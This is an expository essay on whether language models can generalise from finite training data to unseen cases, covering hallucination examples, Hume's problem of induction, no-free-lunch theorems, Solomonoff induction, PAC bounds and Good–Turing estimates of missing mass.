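# Learning from partial observations: whether finite training data can reveal the whole distribution, and what follows for trusting language models

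## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers fit it to a very large but finite collection of writing, and people then ask it questions that the collection does not contain. To answer them, the model must generalize from cases it has observed to cases it has not. Some critics hold that nothing in the training data justifies this generalization, and that no collection of text contains all the relevant information. They conclude that people should not trust a model unless something outside it checks its output.

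In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a small example of the step going wrong. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

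Ordinary text contains many sentences that give a name, then "was born on", then a date. A model trained on such text will tend to supply a correctly formatted date for any name. Whether the date is correct depends on whether, and how often, the training text mentioned that person's birthday. If the text never mentioned it, the model has no basis for choosing among the 365 days, because other people's birthdays are no guide. A model that names a day anyway will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

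The same step often succeeds, though. The sum 4,817 + 2,096 may well appear nowhere in a model's training text, but the model can still get it right because other sums follow the same rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a distinction from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala between *arbitrary* facts, which a learner has to observe, and *systematic* facts, which follow from underlying rules. Much of the dispute is over how much of what people ask of models is systematic.

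### Learning from a sample

The *sample* is the finite set of examples that developers train a model on: for a language model, mostly web pages, books and encyclopedias. The *target distribution* is the set of probabilities with which examples of every kind, seen and unseen, arise in the source. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this concrete. Imagine drawing a passage at random from the totality of text produced in a language; the target probability of a string of words is its share among all passages of the same length. Researchers often write p for the target and p̂ ("p-hat") for the model's approximation, and the aim of the first stage of training then fits on one line:

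p̂(next token | text so far) ≈ p(next token | text so far)

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. A model that got every next-token probability right would therefore get the entire distribution right.

*Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch's philosophical account of how language models learn, describes the training procedure. The training algorithm hides a token in a text, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). The penalty, called the *loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the hidden token. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over billions of words. With base-2 logarithms,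 the loss is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 6.6 bits if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

Averaged over the target distribution, the loss is lowest when p̂ = p. Nobody can compute that average, because only the sample is available. A model gets the lowest possible loss on the sample by copying the sample's own frequencies and giving everything else a probability of zero, which makes it useless on a new sentence. The physicist William Bialek pointed out in *Thinking about the brain* (2002) that no reasonable description of the probabilities of a language is limited to the sequences that appeared in an earlier finite sample. The copying model lacks *generalisation*, which means doing well on examples from the source that lie outside the sample. Developers estimate generalisation by holding some text back from training and measuring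 the loss on that text.

Many theorems about generalisation assume *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) sampling, in which each example is drawn independently from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. Text doesn't fit this assumption well. Pages copy one another, the words of a document depend on the words before them, and what people write about changes from year to year. In *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, Yüksel and Flammarion (2025) studied a simple setting in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Prediction error inside the sample shrank at the best possible rate as the number of tokens grew, but error outside it had an additional term because of this dependence.

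Current products also go through post-training, a later stage in which developers adjust the model with other signals, including human ratings of its answers. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) notes that such ratings carry information about successful communication that raw text lacks. After post-training, the goal is no longer strictly to match p.

### Three things "the whole" can mean

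The claim that a model has, or has not, learned the whole from a part can mean more than one thing, and it is easy to switch between meanings partway through an argument.

"The whole" can mean the distribution that the text came from. A model captures it if its probabilities match those of the source, falsehoods included. Matching the source therefore does not guarantee truth. If a tenth of the source's text on a subject repeats a popular misconception, a perfect copy will repeat it a tenth of the time. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) uses a coin to show that matching the source does not guarantee the best answers either. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a model that matches it answers "heads" 70 per cent of the time and predicts the next toss correctly in 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always answers "heads" is correct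 in 70 per cent of cases, even though it misrepresents the coin.

The whole may instead be the set of valid statements, meaning everything a model could output without error. A model can easily stay inside this set if it doesn't have to cover all of it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only reproduces passages from an error-free sample. Both models describe how people write very poorly. A model that perfectly matched an error-free source would also avoid errors, but the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), associates that ideal with infinite training data.

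The whole may also be the world that the text describes. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) models text as the work of speakers with differing beliefs about the world. A language model's target is then an average over the worlds those speakers might have in mind, and the data don't record which one lies behind a given text. An answer can therefore be valid given the words of the prompt but wrong for the situation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of error covers only the prompt and the response, so it excludes such cases.

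### The argument in seven steps

The critics' case usually comes in pieces. What follows is a reconstruction that puts the pieces in order, rather than any one author's text.

1. Training shows a model only a finite part of the whole.
2. That part is compatible with many different wholes.
3. The model's choice among them rests on its inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer one account over another that fits the data equally well), not on the data.
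4. Good results on tests do not show that the choice was right.
5. The data omit relevant information, so that even a perfect account of their source would be incomplete.
6. The model cannot itself tell where it has gone wrong.
7. Therefore trusting the model requires an external monitor, a check on its outputs by something other than the model.

Training is certainly finite (1), and the data contain only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, while the largest training sets contain trillions of tokens (more than 10¹²). Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but many are not.

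That partial data are compatible with many wholes (2) is a matter of logic. A finite register of births, for example, is consistent with every possible assignment of birthdays to the people it leaves out. It follows that something besides the data has to settle the choice (3), but only in a weak sense, because two hypotheses can both be possible given the data and still differ greatly in probability. A thousand tosses with 700 heads do not strictly rule out a fair coin, but they make one very implausible if the tosses are i.i.d. With assumptions about sampling, the data can therefore greatly narrow the choice, and how much they leave to inductive bias becomes a statistical question. The claim about tests (4) is also statistical. A large enough test on cases drawn in the same way as later ones limits the probable average error on those later cases, but not the error on each single case or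 on cases drawn some other way.

Whether the data omit anything relevant (5) is mostly an empirical question, and the answer will differ between, for example, arithmetic and one patient's medical history. Part of the question is mathematical, because no amount of processing can recover a fact from text that contains no trace of it.

Whether a model can tell where it has gone wrong (6) is largely an empirical question. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and his co-authors, argues that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This is clearly right in principle. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a fixed table of questions and answers plus a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and so never makes anything up. It remains open whether a general-purpose model can avoid false answers nearly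 as well without becoming just as narrow.

The conclusion (7) introduces a standard for trust that appears in none of the premises. The philosophers Kallay and Gehrman set a demanding one in *Why AI is a know-it-all know-nothing*. They hold that trust requires knowing whether and how each output is justified, which users cannot get from a language model. Someone satisfied with a known, low error rate would require less. The conclusion also assumes that a monitor is better placed than the model, and it may not be. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers supervisors who score a model's answers. If two states of the world look identical to a supervisor, the scores are the same in both, and training on those scores cannot teach a model to distinguish them.

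### Critics and defenders

Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, comes closest to the whole argument. He distinguishes three things: the process that produces text, given both the earlier words and the circumstances (facts, intentions, goals); the law of text alone, which averages over those circumstances; and the distribution that a model actually learns. He then supposes that the model has learned the law of text perfectly, which sets aside worries about finite samples and inductive bias. Even then, the words so far may fit a situation other than the actual one. In his mathematical example, the ideal predictor is then overconfident, and it cannot compute the size of the discrepancy because that would require knowing the circumstances that were averaged out.

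Two arguments here lead to the same conclusion. The first concerns having too little data, so adding data weakens it. The second is that the data lack something, and adding more text with the same omission does not weaken it. Corielli's conclusion is milder than the demand for an external monitor may suggest. He thinks models are most reliable where the text itself states the relevant circumstances, as program code often does together with its tests and error messages, and his "external observer" can be a compiler or a database as well as a person.

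Citizens and Technology Lab's August 2026 post *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* argues that producing a correct answer requires at least enough information to judge whether it is correct, and that this information lies with the person who has the problem and in the world around them, not in the training data. In the post's example, a model might design a building that would do well in most places. If the site is on a flood plain, which is unusual among existing buildings, the design will probably not account for that, and a non-expert user may not think to mention it.

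This is a good example of missing information, but the post draws a stronger conclusion, that a system unable to distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones produces correct ones only by accident. That does not follow, because a model that gets 99 out of 100 unseen sums right is not doing so by accident. The post itself accepts that statistical inference can make good guesses most of the time, provided that known and unknown data are predictably related. The two sides disagree about whether they are.

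The most general form of the opposing view is a remark that *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, May 2025) attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "humanity has found a universal way to approximate distributions". Plečko and colleagues are doubtful, and cite a result by the statistician Charles Stone. For an unknown differentiable function of d variables, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks with the sample size n only as n^(−1/(2+d)). With ten variables, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples. But that rate applies when the learner can assume only that the function is smooth. Language has much more structure than that, so the result does not refute Altman by itself.

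Mathematics gives him some support on a narrower point. *All or None* (2024) reports that theorists have proved that models of the same general form as next-token predictors can approximate any conditional distribution as closely as one likes, given large enough internal representations. The proof is for real-valued inputs, though similar results may hold for tokens. It concerns which distributions a model can represent, and doesn't show whether training on a finite sample will arrive at the right one.

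Pietsch bases his defence on performance, writing that language models "reason inductively from known to unknown word sequences, and they do so successfully". He points to meaningful sentences that occur nowhere in the training text, and to the regular fall in loss on test text as developers add data, parameters and computation. He also holds that the method presupposes nothing about language itself, only a few choices about the model's architecture, which comes close to denying that inductive bias decides how a model generalises. If the observed cases leave the unobserved ones open, it is hard to see how those choices could assume nothing about language.

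## Why observed cases do not settle unobserved ones

David Hume described the gap between observed and unobserved cases in 1739, and in the 1990s computer scientists proved a version of it as a theorem about learning programs. Both bear on the critics' premises that partial data fit many different wholes (premise 2) and that inductive bias, not the data, determines which one a learner infers (premise 3).

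### Hume's dilemma and Goodman's "grue"

Hume gave the example of someone who expects the next loaf of bread to be nourishing because all the bread they have eaten so far has been. He accepted that people reason this way, but asked what argument supports the step from the past loaves to the next one.

Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reconstructs Hume's reasoning as a dilemma. Inferring the future from the past seems to need a premise, the *uniformity principle*, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Any argument for that principle must rely either on reason alone or on experience. Reason alone can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny, and "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Arguing from experience that the principle will continue to hold because it has held so far assumes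 the principle itself. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of habit, which in machine learning terms is an inductive bias.

Probability theory can show that the next loaf will probably be nourishing, but only under certain starting assumptions. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back. If n of N draws were white, the next is white with probability (n + 1)/(N + 2), so 90 white balls in 100 draws give 91/102, or about 0.89. The rule assumes that the draws are independent for any given proportion of white balls, and that every proportion was equally probable before the first draw. Treating every proportion as equally probable looks impartial, but so does treating every *sequence* of colours as equally probable. Under that assumption, the next ball is white with probability one half, whatever the earlier draws were.

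Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty in the 1950s. An object is *grue* if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation implies that an emerald first observed after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. The assumption that the future resembles the past therefore has no content until one says in which respects. For example, someone aged 39 has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but that is no reason to expect them to be under 40 on the next one.

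The difficulty also affects arithmetic. A finite list of sums fits ordinary addition, but it fits equally well a rule that agrees with addition on every sum in the list and gives 5 everywhere else. Anyone who calls addition *systematic*, unlike an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, is already treating one continuation of the list as the natural one.

Philosophers including Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton conclude that there is no single uniformity principle. Each inference rests on its own factual assumption, for instance that loaves made from the same ingredients have similar effects on the body. Evidence for that assumption depends on a further assumption, so a regress replaces the circularity Hume identified. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Sober thinks the sceptical problem remains much the same.

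### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem about *supervised learning*, in which a program receives labelled examples and has to label new ones. When there are two possible labels, every learner has an average error rate of one half on cases outside the training sample, the same as random guessing, if the average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling all the cases.

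*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose a learner has tried five kinds and found none tasty. The other three can be labelled T or N in 2³ = 8 ways. The table compares a learner that predicts "not tasty" for all three with one that makes an odder prediction.

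| Truth about the three untried kinds | Correct out of 3 if the prediction is N, N, N | Correct out of 3 if the prediction is T, N, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N, N | 3 | 1 |
| N, N, T | 2 | 2 |
| N, T, N | 2 | 0 |
| N, T, T | 1 | 1 |
| T, N, N | 2 | 2 |
| T, N, T | 1 | 3 |
| T, T, N | 1 | 1 |
| T, T, T | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The averages must be equal. For any one untried kind, four of the eight rows have T and four have N, so either guess is right in half of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes this count. With k possible labels and n cases, m of them observed, k^(n−m) labellings still fit the data. Someone who began by treating all kⁿ labellings as equally probable must treat the remaining ones as equally probable too, so more data rule out more labellings without making one label for an unseen case more probable than another.

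Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the method that did best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that did worst.

The theorem depends on scoring each prediction as either right or wrong, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it can fail for other measures. Logarithmic loss, the penalty used to train language models, is one of them. With all labellings weighted equally, a learner that always gives each label a probability of one half loses 1 bit per unseen case, while one that gives a label a probability of 0.9 loses about 1.74 bits on average. Learners are therefore no longer equivalent under this loss, but the best one assigns one half to each label regardless of the training data.

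### Whether to average over all worlds

Weighting all labellings equally is the same assumption as weighting all colour sequences in the urn equally. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this assumption defines a random universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert answered that one could also average over all possible weightings, and that as many of these favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this makes the same assumption again, about weightings instead of labellings. They think Wolpert has to justify his average and has not done so.

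A weaker result, which needs no averaging, is that every learner that is a fixed function from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the table, whatever a learner predicts for the three untried kinds, one row makes all three predictions wrong, and another learner would have got that row entirely right. Premise 3 is therefore correct at least in that every such learner has an inductive bias and no bias suits every situation.

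Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms are *model-dependent*, which means that their output depends on both the data and the model (a set of hypotheses, or prior probabilities over them) that the user supplies. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to its model. If one of the hypotheses is good, choosing the one with the fewest errors on a large enough sample will probably give good results, and choosing the one with the most errors will not. However, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no model has an absolute justification, one that holds in every situation.

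For a language model, much of this choice is the choice of architecture, which determines what the network can compute and which patterns it learns easily.

### What a learner brings to the data

*What Rose Petals Teach Us about Induction*, a blog post, measures how inductive bias affects learning in a dice puzzle. A player sees five dice and a number, and must work out the rule that connects them. The rule is to count the pips that surround a central pip, so a three scores 2, a five scores 4 and every other face scores nothing. The post's author trained several programs on increasing numbers of examples until they scored every new roll correctly. Linear regression on the five face values never succeeded, because no weighted sum of those values matches the rule. A general-purpose neural network needed more than a thousand examples, even after an automated search through hundreds of configurations.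 A network designed to ignore the order of the dice needed six, but it could never have learned a rule in which order mattered.

In this experiment, the bias determined which rules a program could learn and how many examples it needed, and the examples then determined which of those rules it learned. Premise 3 is misleading if readers take it to mean that the data had no part in choosing the rule.

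Goodman's problem also arises here. On ordinary dice, the rule gives the same answers as "subtract one from odd numbers and ignore even ones", so no number of rolls can distinguish the two. On twelve-sided dice, the pips are arranged differently because the faces are pentagonal, and the arithmetic version gives wrong answers for a five and a six.

The post then compares n-gram models, the oldest type of language model, with transformers, the networks behind most current ones. An n-gram model has a separate parameter for every combination of n words. Even for n = 5, almost all of these combinations are missing from any training set, and what the model learns about one combination doesn't carry over to others. Transformers make each prediction from a weighted combination of the earlier tokens, which suits features of language such as pronouns that refer back to a name. Researchers learned from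 experiments, not by deduction, that this bias suits language so well.

Pietsch thinks that language models presuppose nothing about language. He instead attributes their success to *variational induction*, which finds general relationships by varying the circumstances of a phenomenon and observing what changes. John Stuart Mill's method of difference is the classic form, and experimental science relies on it. For a language model, the phenomenon is the next token and the circumstances are the earlier tokens and their positions. In "The capital of France is", replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the next word, whereas putting "Today" at the front does not. With enough varied text, training can separate the tokens that make a difference from those that don't. On Pietsch's view, the trained model amounts to a vast collection of probabilistic laws that connect combinations of tokens with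 probabilities for the next one.

This explains why a model can handle new sentences, and why varied text is more useful than repeated text. Assumptions are still needed, because no collection of text varies every circumstance. Even if a word made no difference in the observed contexts, that is a reason to ignore it in a new one only when the new context is similar in the relevant respects. In Goodman's emerald example, the relevant circumstance is whether the time is before or after t, and nobody can vary that before t, when the prediction has to be made. Pietsch himself discusses simplicity, underdetermination and homogeneity as aspects of the method. The disagreement may be partly about whether such conditions count as assumptions about language or only about inference.

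### Simplicity

A learner that must prefer some hypotheses to others traditionally prefers simpler ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this preference suits the real world. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Random strings can almost never be compressed by much. The probability that a random string can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in 500,000 for k = 20. Yet Goldblum and colleagues, using small trained networks, compressed most of the labels they tested from image collections and tables of data far below their original size. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random, which Wolpert's average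 assumes.

They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Even untrained, randomly initialised GPT-2 networks produced simple ten-digit binary strings far more often than complex ones.

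These models are old, but the result for untrained networks still matters because their outputs can reflect only the bias of their design. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of how to build models, but their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. Ten binary symbols are very different from problems in medicine or law, and the compressible datasets are ones that people have already collected.

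Simplicity also depends on the language of description. In a language with a word for "grue" but none for "green", "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter hypothesis. More generally, Muhlstein (2020) proves in *The Relativity of Induction* that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite set of observations, and any ordering of those hypotheses, some universal programming language ranks them by length in that order. Switching between two given languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, so enough data will eventually outweigh the choice of language. But that amount can be arbitrarily large, so the finite data we actually have may not be enough.

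*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) therefore counts the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. To explain why a network generalises, one has to show that it tends to learn simple functions and also explain why functions that are simple *in that network's terms* tend to be right. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence that such functions often are right, but this is evidence about the world, and no theorem guarantees that they will be.

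### Solomonoff's bound

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict without ruling out any computable hypothesis. Imagine a sequence of 0s and 1s that arrives one symbol at a time. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be all the computable probability distributions that might generate it, and give each a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The predictor uses their weighted mixture:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

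Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that this predictor does almost as well as any of its components. Since w(i)μᵢ(x) is one of the terms in the sum, ξ(x) is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of μᵢ by at most −log w(i). If μᵢ is the true source, averaging over the sequences it generates gives a bound on total expected error:

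Σₜ E[log μᵢ(next symbol | first t symbols) − log ξ(next symbol | first t symbols)] ≤ −log w(i)

No predictor can beat the true source on average, so none of the terms in the sum is negative. The sum covers infinitely many predictions but has a finite total, so the expected excess loss per prediction must approach zero. If the true source has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total expected excess loss is at most 100 bits, and no more than 1,000 predictions can have an expected excess above a tenth of a bit.

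This result is impressive, but its conditions are strict. The source must be computable, which nobody can check. The learner must see the correct symbol after each prediction and keep learning indefinitely, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The bound also depends on the learner's prior weights, which are themselves an inductive bias.

Moreover, no computer program can carry out the method, as an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, since a program can generate it, yet the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. So every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

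The bound also concerns only predictions along the sequence that the source produces. If the source produces only 1s, the mixture will soon predict another 1 after 1111 with near certainty. But the bound does not constrain what it would predict after 1110, because that history never occurs. It constrains predictions after rare histories only weakly. If a history has a probability of one in a billion, an excess loss of a million bits after it adds only a thousandth of a bit to the total. An unusual prompt to a language model may be such a history. Even an ideal predictor with a finite total error could therefore be wrong about much of the distribution.

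Some researchers treat Solomonoff's method as a gold standard that practical systems approximate. Sterkenburg considers this claim nearly empty, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine. Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave neural networks random parameters and found that the networks tended to compute simple functions, as measured by a common compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting as a description of one particular bias, and thinks the useful question is which kinds of data that bias suits.

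### Whether past success is evidence

A developer could defend the bias of current models by citing its excellent record on text outside their training data. Hume would object that relying on this record assumes the future will resemble the past.

Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable method, think this objection asks too much. As Henderson explains, they distinguish two kinds of circularity. An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises is worthless, but using induction to argue that induction works doesn't do this. If induction is in fact reliable, someone can gain justified beliefs by using it without first proving that it is reliable.

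Sceptics point out that a bad rule can support itself in the same way. *Counterinduction*, the rule of expecting observed patterns not to continue, has mostly failed so far, so by its own standard it should now start to succeed. The philosopher David Papineau, who defends the inductive argument for induction, concedes that it cannot persuade a sceptic or a counterinductivist. In his view, it was never meant to, and it is useful for checking that people's existing beliefs are consistent.

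Gerhard Schurz tries to justify induction without circularity by applying it to methods of prediction. His *meta-inductive* strategy combines the predictions of all available methods and gives more weight to those that have done better. He proves that in the long run this strategy matches the best available method, whatever the data. Since ordinary induction has done best so far, he argues, it is reasonable to favour it now. Sterkenburg objects that this justifies following the combined strategy, which would stop favouring ordinary induction if another method began to do better. At most, the argument supports using ordinary induction for the next prediction.

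The reliabilist answer seems right for practical purposes, but it justifies trust in a model only if the model's bias is in fact reliable for the cases in question. The sceptical answer is harder to refute, but it gives no reason to distrust language models in particular, since it applies equally to bridges, medicines and any external monitor that people trust for its record. Goodman's problem is more useful to the critics, because a good record on some cases doesn't show which new cases are relevantly similar, and two models with the same record may differ on the next case.

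Muhlstein also argues that a model's inductive bias partly reflects earlier observations of the world, even though it isn't part of the training sample. Researchers choose architectures in light of earlier experiments, and their own expectations come from science, culture and ultimately evolution. Premise 3 can lead people to contrast "bias" with "evidence", which overlooks this connection.

### What "without evidence" can mean

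Nothing proves a model's predictions about unseen cases, just as nothing proves that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing. People who complain that a model generalises without evidence may mean this lack of proof.

It could also mean that any support for the model depends on assumptions. This is true too, and a better algorithm would not change it, because every learner a computer can run fails in some situations where another would succeed. This is a good reason to ask what a particular model assumes and where those assumptions hold.

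The critics' argument depends on the much stronger claim that the model has no support at all for its answers about unobserved cases, and neither Hume nor the no-free-lunch theorem establishes that. The claim is true of some questions, such as a birthday that the training text never mentions, where it is roughly correct to weight the possible answers equally. Equal weighting would be absurd for an unfamiliar sum. Many questions fall between these two, and how much support the model has for them depends on how the training sample was drawn and how large it is.

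## How much of a distribution a finite sample reveals

Statisticians can calculate how well a sample supports conclusions about cases outside it, given some assumptions about where the sample came from. A few thousand examples are enough to answer some questions, but no sample people could ever collect would be enough to answer others.

### Learning one rule from many candidates

The best-known guarantee comes from *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), a theory that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a learner has a finite list H of candidate rules. Each rule labels every possible case yes or no, and one of them is true. The learner looks at n labelled examples, discards every candidate that gets any of them wrong, and picks any survivor. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, lecture notes for a Princeton course, prove that with probability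 at least 1 − δ the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε, provided that

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates. The proof is short. Call a candidate bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad candidate labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Even if every candidate were bad, the probability that any of them survived would be below |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

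With 100 bits, one can specify |H| = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, rules. For an error rate of 1 per cent (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives (69.3 + 3.0)/0.01, or about 7,200 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of |H|.

This weakens the claim that inductive bias, not the data, determines what a learner infers (premise 3). Many candidates may fit the 7,200 examples and still disagree about unseen cases. But with 95 per cent probability, every candidate that fits is right at least 99 per cent of the time, so it makes little difference which one the learner picks. Inductive bias still matters because it determines which candidates are on the list.

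The guarantee requires that the training examples be i.i.d. and that the test cases come from the same distribution, according to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science. Goodman's emeralds don't meet the second condition, because all the observed ones come from before time t and the predictions are about later ones.

The true rule must also be on the list. If it might not be, the learner can only pick the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the sample. The learner then needs (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²) examples, according to slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. With the same numbers as before, that is about 360,000, or fifty times as many. The guarantee is also weaker, because the chosen rule's true error rate will probably be at most one percentage point above its error rate on the sample, which may itself be high.

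Finally, the guarantee applies to average accuracy. If one case in 200 concerns a rare disease, a rule with a 1 per cent error rate could be wrong about all of those cases.

### Unrelated facts and whole distributions

A rule that takes 100 bits to state may cover an unlimited number of cases, as the rule for addition does, but 100 bits of unrelated facts can record the birthdays of only 11 people, since each birthday takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 365). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies learning theory to facts without structure, such as birthdates, and finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of facts. It also claims that eliminating hallucination on open-ended questions about such facts would take exponential amounts of data. This second claim is much stronger, and it is not true of a model that can decline to answer.

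A language model also has a harder task than labelling cases yes or no, because it must estimate probabilities. If a distribution has k possible outcomes and the learner knows nothing else about it, the required sample size is on the order of k/ε², where ε is the *total variation distance*, the largest error in the estimated probability of any set of outcomes. In a sample of n draws, the observed frequency of an outcome with probability p typically differs from p by about √(p/n). The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or about ½√(k/n) for k equally likely outcomes. This equals ε when n = k/(4ε²), which is roughly 900,000 draws for 365 outcomes and ε = 0.01.

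A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token strings. The formula requires about 8 × 10²⁴ draws for even a rough estimate (ε = 0.1). A training set of ten trillion tokens would contain at most 10¹³ different five-token strings, or about one in every 30 billion possible strings.

Statisticians call this the *curse of dimensionality*. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000, so the number of samples required grows exponentially with string length. Plečko and colleagues raise the same problem for statistics about populations. Forty yes-or-no questions about a person, for example, have 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible sets of answers, over a hundred times the number of people alive.

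Learning is possible when a distribution's structure reduces the number of quantities to estimate. If the answers to the forty questions are independent of one another, forty probabilities determine the whole distribution. If each answer depends only on the previous one, 79 probabilities determine it, one for the first question and two for each of the other 39. In either case, several thousand questionnaires could give a good estimate of the whole distribution, even though almost all possible sets of answers would be missing from the sample.

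If the learner assumes the wrong structure, more data will not correct the error. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so a trigram model has to give "her mind" the same probability q after each. If it always completes the sentence with one of these two phrases, it is wrong with probability 1 − q about the woman and q about the man. The average error is one half whatever the value of q, so training on more text cannot reduce it.

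Kalai and colleagues think some mistakes of recent models have a similar cause. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out intermediate reasoning, counts letters reliably. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's errors come from the model rather than the sample. Counting letters is hard for these models partly because they receive words as tokens, such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE", instead of as letters.

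### Estimating what the sample missed

Most possible strings are gibberish that nobody would write, so counting them all makes a language look harder to learn than it is. A more useful quantity is the *missing mass*, the total probability of all outcomes that did not appear in the sample. If the missing mass is 0.2, the next draw has a one-in-five chance of being something new.

It might seem impossible to estimate this from the sample itself, but in 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the number of outcomes that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of draws. Suppose that a small collection of text contains 20 sentences, each stating one person's birthday:

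| Times the collection mentions a person | Number of people | Number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **9** | **20** |

Four people appear exactly once in the 20 sentences, so the next sentence has an estimated 4/20, or 20 per cent, chance of being about someone new. The estimate divides by the number of sentences. Dividing by the nine people would instead give the share of people who appear only once, which is 44 per cent.

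To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 20 sentences at random. The other 19 don't mention the same person only if the removed sentence is one of the four singletons. The share of singletons is therefore how often a sentence mentions someone the rest of the sample doesn't, and the next sentence should mention someone new about as often.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites proofs that, for any distribution, the estimate of the missing mass is very probably within about 1/√n of the true value, ignoring logarithmic factors. We can therefore estimate from a sample how much of the distribution it lacks, but not what is missing. This matters for the critics' argument because the bound requires no assumption about what the unseen cases are like.

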